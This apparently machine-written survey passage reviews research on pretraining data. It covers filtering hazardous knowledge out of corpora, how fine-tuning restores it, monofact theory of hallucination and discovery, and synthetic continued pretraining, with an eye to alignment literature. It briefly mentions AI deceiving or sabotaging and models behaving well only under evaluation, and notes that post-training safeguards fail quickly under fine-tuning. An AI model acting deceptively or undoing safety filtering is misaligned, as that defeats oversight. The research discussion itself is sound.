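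Liu and colleagues found that mixing code in early works better than switching to code alone later, and the same was true of mathematics. In a model with 160 million parameters, a mixture with 12% mathematics lowered the loss on word problems from 1.163 to 1.114, whereas continued pretraining on mathematics alone lowered it only to 1.159. The best share of code depended on when it was introduced. A share of 80% gave the best results on code when introduced after about 12 billion of the 128 billion training tokens, but did much worse than 10% when introduced after 105 billion.

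### Taking a subject out

Most removal experiments aim to prevent misuse. Developers want a model that lacks certain dangerous knowledge but keeps everything else, so they train one model on the full corpus and another on a filtered version. Comparing the two also shows how much a model's competence in a subject depends on pretraining text about it.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to score every document for harmful content, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the documents that scored above a threshold and one without them. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both corpora had the same number of documents.

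Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the relative fall in the part above chance was

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} \approx 33\%$$

The filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. The experiment shows that a filter can separate a subject from related ones, but the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance on the filtered subject, so its score had less room to fall than that of a model trained to a high score.

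Identifying which documents belong to the subject was also difficult. The most accurate classifier in preliminary tests used a much stronger model, but when the researchers added it as a second stage, the filter slightly increased the hazardous-knowledge score. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the model-written ones used in the preliminary tests. Chen, Tucker and colleagues also suggest influencing a model's behaviour by removing AI research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage, which would remove part of the alignment literature.

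*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed much more text. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in a midtraining stage, and filtered out documents about biology that could help someone cause harm. Their strong filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in midtraining, including some harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on the sensitive questions when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

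The gap between filtered and unfiltered models seems to grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from an educational web corpus but tried to keep biology, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To match the largest filtered model's loss on medical papers, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute if the filter had removed whole documents, and over 7,000 times less if it had removed individual medical tokens wherever they occurred. Filtered models of this size scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but were not noticeably worse at biology.

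Removing tokens probably works much better than removing whole documents because models also learn about a subject from passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Similarly, a corpus with no alignment papers would still contain descriptions of alignment results in machine learning papers, news stories and discussions of chatbots.

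The effect of size can be reconciled with the BETR results, in which larger models gained less from filtering. BETR measured average performance on general tasks, whereas Rathi and Radford measured performance on the subject they had removed. A large model may learn better from varied text, so irrelevant pages would harm it less and losing a whole subject would harm it more. Both results are reasons to keep specialist text in a large model's corpus if the developer wants the model to know the specialty.

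### Restoring what the filter removed

If a model can easily catch up on a missing subject, the subject's share of the pretraining corpus hardly matters. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could catch up by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the sensitive subject. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models persisted through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not narrow the gap either.

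If the removed documents were of average length, however, the filter took about 42 billion tokens out of the pretraining corpus alone. The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning were less than 1% of that. The experiment shows that a little specialist text at the end of training does not replace a great deal of text throughout, but it did not test what would happen if developers put all of the missing text back.

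*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of restoring withheld data. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. The study withheld viral proteins from the pretraining data of a model with three billion parameters. It then fine-tuned the model on laboratory measurements that included viral proteins and tested how well it ranked the results of other viral experiments. The model's rank correlation with the measurements was still 0.063 below that of the unfiltered model. When the filtered model was trained on the withheld proteins before the same fine-tuning, no measurable gap remained.

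Fine-tuning can also bring a filtered language model's loss on the removed subject back down. *DETER* (2026) measures how many tokens of medical fine-tuning a filtered model needs before its loss on medical papers equals that of an unfiltered one. It proposes a training method that actively suppresses the subject, because catching up then takes substantially longer than it does after filtering. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal skill, since recall collapsed in some continued pretraining runs even as loss fell.

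The protein result may be the better guide for alignment, even though amino acid sequences are very different from arguments. If the whole alignment literature amounts to 100 million tokens, a developer can train on all of it several times at any stage. Late training may not supply the background needed to learn from those papers, but in alignment most of that background is general machine learning, which a large model has already seen.

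Supplying the missing text in the prompt worked much faster. O'Brien and colleagues had a model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model performed well. The filtered models lacked the knowledge in their weights but could still use it when it was in the prompt. This agrees with the earlier finding that including a Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt removes a model's disadvantage on rare facts.

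However, the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could trivially answer from the abstract, and they always supplied the right abstract. A model could therefore pass the test without the background needed to find and judge papers itself.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to deepen the models' ignorance by mixing synthetic documents containing false biology into midtraining. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on these documents often raised a filtered model's score on the sensitive questions. They suspect that biological-sounding text, even when false, made the model more familiar with the field's concepts and so better at exploiting hints in the questions. Synthetic alignment papers could have the same effect, so a developer who trains a model on them and sees a higher multiple-choice score cannot assume that the model has learned their content.

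### How developers test a single source

Training a large model twice to test each source of text would cost far too much, so developers run smaller experiments. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the procedure for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active per token.

For midtraining, the company tests each new source in a smaller model over a shorter run. Half of the training text comes from the stable mixture of the previous large run and half from the new source. Every test uses the same mixture recipe, so the developers can compare sources and see whether one damages an unrelated ability. They also make training deterministic, which lets them trace a sudden jump in the loss to the batch that caused it and inspect that batch for corrupted or repetitive documents.

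For pretraining, Reflection tests changes on a series of models with roughly 300 million to six billion active parameters. The developers first fit a curve that predicts the baseline's loss from its computing budget, $L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^b + c$. If a changed corpus reaches loss $L$ with budget $C$, its compute efficiency is

$$\text{CE} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

The measure is the compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the new run used. A value of 1.10 means the baseline would need 10% more compute. Reflection treats changes of 5% or less as noise and has found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters.

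If the final run will go through a source four times, a short test run on the full source might not get through it even once. Reflection therefore shrinks every source in proportion to the length of the test run, so that the number of passes is about the same as in the final run.

These procedures suit sources with billions of tokens better than an alignment literature of 100 million tokens. A half-and-half test with two billion tokens would need ten copies of that literature, more than the four to seven repetitions that the Olmo developers allow. If a test run had 1% of the final run's tokens, Reflection's proportional sampling would leave one million tokens of alignment text, or about 100 papers at 10,000 tokens each. A source that makes up 0.01% of the corpus would also be unlikely to change the loss on general web pages and code enough to pass the 5% threshold, even if it taught the model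 something important about alignment.

A half-and-half test can still show whether the text can teach a model anything, but not how much of the effect would remain at a share of 0.7%. The arithmetic results of Petty and colleagues show that effects need not grow in proportion to the share. The developers would also need a test of alignment research that a small model can partly pass, such as a set of rated arguments or predictions about experiments.

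### A small field inside machine learning

The removal experiments worked because medicine and hazardous biology have fairly clear borders, and because researchers could check that the model still knew neighbouring subjects. Alignment is not clearly separate from machine learning. A paper on training models from human preferences belongs to both, and so does much work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A filter broad enough to catch all of this work would also remove the methods that every machine learning researcher uses. If the filtered model then did worse at alignment research, researchers couldn't tell whether it lacked knowledge of alignment or of machine learning. A narrow filter would leave so much related text that a small effect would be just as hard to interpret.

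Token-level filtering might reduce the problem. Rathi and Radford found that it harms a model's ability in biology less than document filtering does when both reduce its ability in medicine by the same amount. Researchers could remove only the passages on certain topics from each paper, such as scheming or overseeing models more capable than their supervisors. The result would then apply to those topics, not to the whole field.

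The overlap also suggests that extra alignment text would help most with specific findings and the field's own arguments, because the rest of the corpus has fewer substitutes for these than for coding or statistics. The benefit seems more likely for findings than for arguments, since knowledge questions gained most from BETR and lost most from filtering. None of these experiments tested whether a model can judge an argument about an unsolved problem.

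Removing a subject and adding more of it also involve different changes in quantity. A filtering experiment compares almost no text on a subject with the usual amount. The developer of a current model, whose corpus very likely already includes much of the public alignment literature, has to decide whether to go from the usual amount to several times as much. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of frequency, as it does for trivia, the first copies matter far more than later ones, and the large effects of removing medicine would greatly overstate what a developer could gain by repeating the alignment literature a few more times.

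## Rare facts in the training data and the ability to make discoveries

Repeating a fact in the corpus makes a model more likely to recall it, but research also requires statements that are not in the corpus. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a model's capacity to produce new true statements depends on monofacts, the facts that occur exactly once in its training data. They tested the idea on crystals and DNA, not on alignment. Their theory extends an earlier argument about why language models state falsehoods.

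### Facts seen once and the rate of hallucination

Suppose each of 1,000 notices gives one person's birthday, and 200 of them concern people who appear in no other notice. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next notice will concern someone new as the share of notices whose subject appears only once, here 20%. The reasoning is that a notice removed at random has a 20% chance of concerning someone who appears in none of the other 999, and who would therefore be new to anyone who had read only those.

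Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. If each of $n$ training documents contains one fact, the monofact rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\text{number of facts that occur exactly once}}{n}$$

This estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next document from the same source contains a fact the training data lacked. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, as when rain falls on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance. A calibrated model therefore gives unseen facts roughly as much probability as they have in the source. But it has no means of telling which unseen birthdays are right, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one correct one. Almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. For at least 99% of training sets,

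$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \hat\mu - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The last two terms are small if false statements greatly outnumber true ones and the training set is large.

The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, because a model can learn the rule behind systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523. Facts that occur often are also exempt. Kalai and Vempala note that even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' web pages and in several indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. The titles of alignment papers are probably exempt for the same reason, but the bound does apply to details of an experiment that only the paper itself reports.

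In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise declined to reply would never hallucinate, though its text predictions would be badly calibrated. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues contrast birthdays with the names of capital cities, which appear often in training data and which models seldom get wrong.

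The predicted relation appears in practice, at least in small models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which predict each item from the previous one alone, on 10,000 film records. As the monofact rate increased from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned larger models on invented biographies. In one of these, repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current language models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

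### From hallucination to discovery

Kalai and Vempala assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Under these assumptions, any particular guess is almost certainly wrong, so a model could almost never discover anything. Das and Srivastava (2026) prove a stronger version of this result in *Innovation*. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data, and show that under the same assumptions innovation almost always leads to hallucination. A larger corpus does not help as long as the model keeps innovating.

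Scientists are in a better position than this, because what they already know makes some untested ideas far more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues build this into the theory by dividing all statements into three bands:

- The observed band holds the statements in the training data. Obvious consequences of them also belong here.
- The frontier holds plausible conjectures. Given the training data, each has a probability of between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true.
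- The arbitrary band holds everything else. Here the original assumptions still apply, and almost every statement is false.

A discovery is a true statement from the frontier. Let $\gamma$ be the average probability of truth among the frontier statements a model produces, counting each statement as often as the model produces it. Then on average a share $\gamma$ of its frontier output consists of discoveries and the remaining $1-\gamma$ of hallucinations. Since $\gamma$ must lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

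$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \le \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{frontier hallucinations}} \le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, a model makes at least one discovery for every nine hallucinations on the frontier, and at most three for every seven. The ratio would be better if the frontier were made up of nearly certain statements, but the science would only be incremental.

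The monofact rate enters when the theory turns from this ratio to the total amount of discovery. Let $D$ be the expected probability that an output is a discovery, $\varepsilon$ the model's calibration error, and $\rho$ the share of its unseen output that falls in the arbitrary band. Leaving out terms that become small with enough data and enough possible falsehoods, the bounds are

$$\alpha(1-\rho)(\hat\mu-\varepsilon) \;\le\; D \;\le\; \beta(\hat\mu+\varepsilon)$$

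The upper bound holds because the probability a model assigns to the frontier exceeds the missing mass by at most the calibration error, and at most a share $\beta$ of that probability falls on true statements. The lower bound holds because the model assigns at least $\hat\mu-\varepsilon$ to unseen statements. A share $1-\rho$ of this probability falls on the frontier, and at least a share $\alpha$ of that falls on true statements. Both bounds assume that the model's probabilities separate frontier statements from statements it has already seen.

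Suppose the monofact rate is 0.4, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay at 0.1 and 0.3, and half of the model's unseen output falls in the arbitrary band. Ignoring calibration error, the share of outputs that are discoveries has a floor of $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.02$ and a ceiling of $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. This ceiling does not account for the output lost to the arbitrary band. If exactly 0.4 of the output is unseen, only 0.2 reaches the frontier, so discoveries cannot exceed $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, or 6% of outputs.

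These bounds are too loose to guarantee that more monofacts bring more discoveries. Doubling the monofact rate from 0.4 to 0.8 would move the range from 2%–12% to 4%–24%, and these ranges overlap. The upper bound is six times the lower bound, so only a more than sixfold rise would guarantee an improvement. That is impossible from 0.4 because the rate cannot exceed 1. Uzunoglu and colleagues also concede that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate. Support for the claim that monofacts drive discovery therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

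The floor on the hallucination rate also depends on calibration, and it falls to zero if the calibration error is as large as the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Agents that do alignment research run on models with extensive post-training, so the floor may be of little use in predicting how often they hallucinate.

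### Crystals and DNA edits

In the first experiment, a model has to name a material. The prompt gives the chemical elements, some properties such as stability and electronic character, and the positions of the atoms in the crystal, but not which element is at each position. One training example lists boron, cerium and magnesium with eight positions, and the answer is CeMg₆B. The training materials come from the November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot.

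Uzunoglu and colleagues count monofacts by chemical system, the set of elements in a material. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, belong to the same system. At a monofact rate of 0, every system in the training set has at least two examples, and at a rate of 1, each has exactly one. In the theory, by contrast, a monofact is a single statement. A formula can be new to the model even if its chemical system has appeared several times.

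The second task gives the model a 200-base DNA sequence and a desired change in its regulatory activity (how strongly it switches genes on) in three types of human cell. The model must name the one edit that produces the change, such as replacing the base at position 100 with C. DNA sequences have no natural groups comparable to chemical systems, so a sequence counts as a monofact if no other training sequence overlaps it by more than 150 bases. The researchers held out test examples at random from a dataset published in October 2024.

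They fine-tuned two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, whose knowledge ends in June and August 2024 respectively. For each task, they built equally sized training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the first stage, the models trained on 10,000 materials or 20,000 DNA edits and learned to give the answer directly. In the second, they trained on another 4,000 examples with written reasoning. Claude Opus 5 wrote this reasoning after being given the correct answer, with instructions to present it as if working forward from the problem. Each stage made one pass through its data.

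A test answer counted as a discovery only if it matched the recorded material or edit exactly. The researchers scored one deterministic answer per problem, and separately checked whether any of 16 random samples was correct. In both sciences and for both models, discovery rose with the monofact rate after either stage of training and by either measure. These are the figures for gpt-oss-20b on materials after the second stage, with 16 samples:

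| Prompt | Monofact rate 0 | Monofact rate 0.5 | Monofact rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the atom positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without the atom positions | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

With the positions, going from no monofacts to only monofacts raised discovery by 6.5 percentage points (standard error 1.1), or nearly a third of the starting rate. Without them, the gain was 6.7 points (standard error 1.8). Most of that gain came at monofact rates above 0.5. The rise between rates of 0 and 0.5 was 1.2 points, about as large as its margin of error, so a developer who increased a corpus's monofacts from few to a moderate number might see little change.

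The information in the prompt mattered at least as much as the monofact rate. At a monofact rate of 1, removing the atom positions lowered discovery by 7.2 points. Removing the properties as well, leaving only the list of elements, lowered it to 13.9%, half the original figure. Adding half of Claude's reasoning raised discovery to 56.4%, though that reasoning already pointed towards the answer.

### Possible explanations for the gain

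Uzunoglu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort without retraining it. Higher effort increased discovery overall, but models trained on more monofacts still did better at each level.

When the second stage passed through the same materials three or five times, discovery no longer rose with the monofact rate. The extra passes helped at low rates, while a single pass worked best at high rates. Calibration error now grew with the monofact rate, which the researchers take as support for their theory. A simpler explanation is that after three passes, the model has trained on each system more than once, so none is still a monofact. Both explanations lead to the same practical advice, which is hard to reconcile with the practice of rewriting each fact many times to improve recall.

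A training set with more monofacts also covers more chemical systems, so the gain might have come from variety alone. To test this, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 systems and varied the monofact rate between 0 and 0.4. Discovery still increased with the monofact rate, so the number of systems can't be the whole explanation. But the control also changed how the examples were spread across systems. At a rate of 0, every system had two examples. At 0.4, 4,000 systems had one example each and the other 1,000 had six each. Some of the gain could have come from these heavily covered systems, where a model can learn how one set of elements combines in different ways.

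A more serious problem for the theory is that its mechanism did not operate on the main materials test. More monofacts should lead a model to produce more unseen statements, and so more discoveries and more hallucinations. This happened on held-out materials from the same 2024 snapshot as the training data. On the 2025 materials, however, unseen formulas already made up 98% to 99% of the output at every monofact rate. Their share could hardly grow with more monofacts, but a larger part of the unseen formulas was correct.

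Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the data. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the mix of elements in the 2025 materials is about 13 times as far from the training mix as the held-out 2024 mix is. Their bounds apply only to the source that generated the training data. They also estimated that the share of unseen output in the arbitrary band stayed about the same at all monofact rates. If that estimate is right, the improvement was in $\gamma$, the share of frontier guesses that are true. Under the theory, $\gamma$ can vary between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the theory gives no reason for it to rise with the monofact rate.

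Singletons may teach a model to work out an answer from the prompt. If the training data holds several materials from each system, the model can lower its loss partly by learning which formulas go with which elements. This shortcut helps less when each training material comes from a different system, and it doesn't help with the 72.3% of test materials whose systems are absent from training. If singletons do teach this, that would explain why the guesses got better as well as more adventurous, but nobody has tested it.

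A higher monofact rate also led models to produce more formulas they had never seen when the researchers tested them on materials from their training set, and all of these formulas were wrong. The change in the data that helped with new materials therefore seems to have made the models less reliable on old ones. Someone using a model for research would want it to be reliable on both, unless a search tool supplies the old results.

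### Rare facts from another science

The transfer experiment is the most relevant one for a small field like alignment. Alignment researchers cannot produce thousands of new findings, but other sciences have plenty. If learning rare facts from any science taught a model to make discoveries in general, the size of the alignment literature would matter much less.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tried two versions of this with gpt-oss-20b. In one, the second stage of training combined 4,000 materials at a monofact rate of 1 with 4,000 DNA edits, and only the monofact rate of the DNA edits varied. Discovery of materials generally increased with that rate, though not at every step. At the highest rate, the model trained on both slightly outperformed one trained on the materials alone. In the other version, they took models trained only on DNA edits and tested them on materials. These models did far worse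 than the model trained on materials, and the monofact rate of the DNA data made no difference.

Rare facts from genomics helped only in combination with data about materials. This is direct evidence against treating a large body of outside science as a substitute for a field's own literature. It also gives some hope that outside data may help a field that has a little data of its own. DNA edits and crystal formulas have almost nothing in common, yet the composition of one dataset affected success with the other.

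The benefit was small and was found with a single model and one pair of sciences, with transfer tested in one direction. The mixed model also trained on twice as many examples as the model it slightly outperformed, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of rare facts. The upward trend among the mixed models is better evidence because they all trained on the same number of examples.

The bounds do not predict this transfer. The number of monofacts in a set of DNA edits can be used to estimate how many DNA edits are missing from the set, but not how many crystals are missing. The transfer may occur because varied examples make a model less likely to rely on memorised patterns. The model would then learn the chemistry from the materials data, while the DNA data would reinforce its use of the prompt.

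Machine learning is much closer to alignment than genomics is to crystals, so training on machine learning papers may well transfer better. Even so, the experiment is a reason to include alignment texts in the mixture rather than rely on machine learning papers alone. The number needed is unknown. The researchers compared 4,000 target examples with none, and those 4,000 made up half of the successful mixture, a far larger share than the alignment literature has in any general corpus.

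### Extending the result to pretraining and to alignment

All the monofact rates in these experiments describe fine-tuning data. A chemical system that occurs once among 10,000 fine-tuning examples may have appeared in hundreds of pretraining documents, so the models could draw on background knowledge that the monofact rate doesn't measure. A fact that occurs only once in pretraining may be too rare for a model to learn, and a model cannot build on a result it has not learned. Uzunoglu and colleagues do not determine how later stages of training affect monofacts from earlier ones.

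The monofact rate is also a poor target for developers. In the original argument, it measures how much of a source the sample has missed. Deleting repeated mentions of facts would raise the rate without adding any knowledge. Miao and Kearns draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same theory and recommend repeating some examples to reduce hallucination. Which advice is better depends on whether a wrong guess is worse than a missed discovery.

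A different material with the required properties counts as a failure, so scoring by exact match is strict. But the test is generous in giving the model the elements and the geometry, and in giving credit if just one of 16 samples is correct. A chemist could check the candidates by calculation or in the laboratory. The researchers also did part of the work for the model by posing the problem, with a target they knew to exist.

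Alignment has no comparable list of answers. Many methods might make a small model less deceptive, and requiring an exact match with the one in a later paper would reject most of the good ones. Researchers can instead use a benchmark to score empirical work of this kind. For conceptual work, experts could rate a sample of a model's new arguments to estimate $\gamma$, the share of its plausible conjectures that hold up, but their disagreements and blind spots would affect the estimate.

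It is unclear how to count monofacts in the alignment literature. The theory treats all paraphrases of a statement as one fact, but prose has nothing like the formula in a database to settle which statements belong together. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped short pieces of text by shared wording. Under a fine grouping, nearly every piece counted as unique, and the estimated chance of meeting something new stayed close to 100%. Failing to merge paraphrases inflates the estimate in the same way. For example, many forum posts claim that a model might behave well only while under evaluation, each in different words and with slightly different conditions. This could count as one very common fact or as hundreds of monofacts, depending on how finely one divides it.

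## Turning a small specialist corpus into a large synthetic one

A developer who wants a model to remember a small field's literature can have another model write about that literature at length, then train on the new text. This should help, as varied biographies did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, because each fact appears in many contexts instead of one. The finding about monofacts, which are facts that occur only once in the training data, would also no longer apply to a result that the new corpus restates 300 times. The main experiments use stories, news articles and Wikipedia passages, so their results apply to alignment papers only by analogy.

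### Why a small corpus teaches little

Continued pretraining has worked well in large fields. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) list earlier models for medicine, law, code and mathematics that were trained on 15 billion to 620 billion tokens of specialist text. The team wanted to do the same with 1.3 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the smallest of those corpora.

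A model can learn linear algebra from textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and working code. A new branch of mathematics might exist only in a few textbooks, which give the model far fewer ways to learn each idea.

Training directly on the small corpus made Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, worse at answering questions about the documents, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes and the amount of general text mixed in. They suggest two reasons. Heavy training on a narrow set of texts may damage the model's general command of English. The documents also present each fact in only one form, and a model that has read "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

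### How EntiGraph works

Yang, Band and colleagues call their method EntiGraph. It has two writing steps and a training step:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts. For a linear algebra textbook, the list might include "linear space", "vector" and "singular value decomposition".
2. The same model receives the document again, together with two or three entities from the list, and writes an analysis of how they relate in that document. It does this for many pairs and triples.
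3. The target model continues pretraining on these analyses, mixed with general web text so that it forgets less of what it knew.

The second step produces the variety. A list of 30 entities contains 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so a short document can yield thousands of texts on different topics. Keeping the document in the prompt also makes the generator less likely to invent facts.

The source corpus was 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark. They ranged from science fiction to journalism and averaged about 5,000 tokens each. GPT-4 Turbo turned these 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, or 350 for each original token, and Llama 3 8B was trained on the synthetic text for two passes.

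The test had 4,609 questions with four possible answers each. The researchers added the article's title and author to every question so that it made sense without the text. GPT-4 answered 51% correctly from memory and 86% with the right document in its prompt, which suggests that the documents were obscure enough for the experiment.

### Accuracy with and without the documents

| Model | From memory | With documents in the prompt |
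|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.22% | 62.60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.81% | 72.60% |
| GPT-4 | 51.30% | 86.09% |

For the two Llama models, a search system chose the passages to put in the prompt. The GPT models received the whole relevant document.

EntiGraph training raised accuracy from memory by 16.73 percentage points. Giving the original model the search system raised it by 20.86 points, so the training achieved 80% of the gain from having the documents available. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, up to the full 455 million. Paraphrasing raised accuracy much less. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rephrase the articles repeatedly using three fixed prompts, but stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was climbing too slowly.

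Adding EntiGraph training to a model with search raised its accuracy by only 2.25 points. Search was easy in this test because every question named the article it was about, and the system found the right article 99.6% of the time. Most of the remaining errors must have come from how the model read and reasoned about the passages. Using GPT-4 to read them instead raised accuracy to 86%, a far larger gain than the extra training gave. An alignment agent with a good search tool might likewise gain little from extra training on papers it can easily find. The training could matter more when the agent doesn't know that a relevant paper exists, but this test did not cover such cases.

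The researchers also trained the models to follow instructions and asked them to summarise articles from memory. GPT-4 counted the important true claims and the false claims in the summaries. When the prompt asked for more detail, the model trained on the raw documents added many false claims and few important true ones. The EntiGraph model added important true claims with only a small increase in false ones. In one example, it compared two articles by the same author, one on American dentistry and one on the film *Fight Club*, although no synthetic text had discussed both. Alignment research often requires comparing papers like this, but one example is weak evidence that the model can do it reliably.

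### A mathematical model of the gains

EntiGraph helps even though it adds no information about the documents. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which entities are points and the relations stated in the source are arrows between them. They assume that a language model memorises the relations it reads and infers nothing further. In each round, the generator picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of arrows from the first to the second. If it finds one, it writes a direct relation from the first entity to each later entity on the chain. For instance, if one page relates A to B and another relates B to C, the synthetic text can relate A to C.

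After $t$ rounds, the share of all possible relations that the model knows is approximately

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share that the source states directly, and $C$ determines how much the synthetic text can eventually add. A share $\mu(k)$ of the relations lie on the chains of $k$ pairs, and $a_k$ is the chance that such a relation appears in a given round. With 100 entities, there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so a relation on the chains of 50 pairs takes about 200 rounds to appear on average, while a relation on the chain of only one pair takes 9,900. The total therefore rises quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and finally levels off.

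The ceiling depends on what can be inferred from the source. If a source states 3% of the relations among 100 entities, the formula puts the ceiling at about 90%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that every chain of relations is a valid inference. In a research literature, a claim linking A to B and another linking B to C may use different definitions, so combining them can produce a false statement.

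The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, but a sum of many exponentials can fit almost any curve that rises ever more slowly. Accuracy had not levelled off when the experiment ended, so the predicted ceiling remains untested.

Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, measured how much of the synthetic text copied short sequences of tokens from the source. For two-token sequences, the share was 23.4% with EntiGraph and 21.4% with paraphrases. For eight-token sequences, it was 0.24% and 0.51%. Both methods thoroughly reworded the source, so rewording alone probably does not explain why EntiGraph did so much better. This gives some support to the idea that new connections matter.

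### What happens without a stronger generator

GPT-4 Turbo is much more capable than Llama 3 8B, so some of the improvement could have come from its knowledge rather than from the documents. To test this, Yang repeated the experiment with 334 million tokens written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is the same size as the model being trained. For any given amount of text, accuracy was lower than with GPT-4 Turbo's text, but it rose at the same rate and showed no sign of levelling off. The final model answered questions from memory more accurately than GPT-4 Turbo did. Most of the benefit therefore does not seem to require a stronger teacher, at least for stories and journalism that a small model can understand.

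Yang's second method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, trains its own generator instead of using an outside one. It finds pairs of similar documents in a pretraining corpus and trains a model to write the second given the first. That model then writes new documents based on ones sampled from the corpus, and a fresh model trains on the real and synthetic text together.

Yang compared this with repeating the real text 20 times, using the same number of training tokens. A third model trained on 10 to 20 times as much unique text, to show how much fresh data would have helped:

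| Model size | Unique real tokens | Training tokens | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.32 points | 5.54 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 0.84 points | 1.73 points |
| 6 billion parameters | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 1.32 points | 2.26 points |

Without help from a stronger model, synthetic text gave 42% to 58% of the benefit of real text, measured by average accuracy on six sets of general questions.

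Even the smallest of these corpora was 100 times the size of a 100-million-token literature, which would contain far fewer pairs of related documents to learn from. A developer could instead train the generator on the whole web and then give it alignment papers as starting points. Yang did not test this on a small field, and the generator can stray far from its source. It turned a guide to San Diego coffee houses into an essay on espresso machines and a promotional piece comparing the city with New York. A document that strays this far from an alignment paper could easily misstate the paper's result.

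### Simpler prompts and more technical subjects

Later work suggests that the entity graph is not essential. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, used seven fixed prompts, which ask a model to do the following with a text:

- explain its key concepts
- draw up a mind map
- infer its consequences
- write searching questions and answers
- invent a case study
- stage a discussion between two readers
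- explain it as a teacher would

With the same number of synthetic tokens, this method matched or beat EntiGraph and several other complex methods. The tests covered Wikipedia passages, the QuALITY articles, and questions that require combining facts from several news articles.

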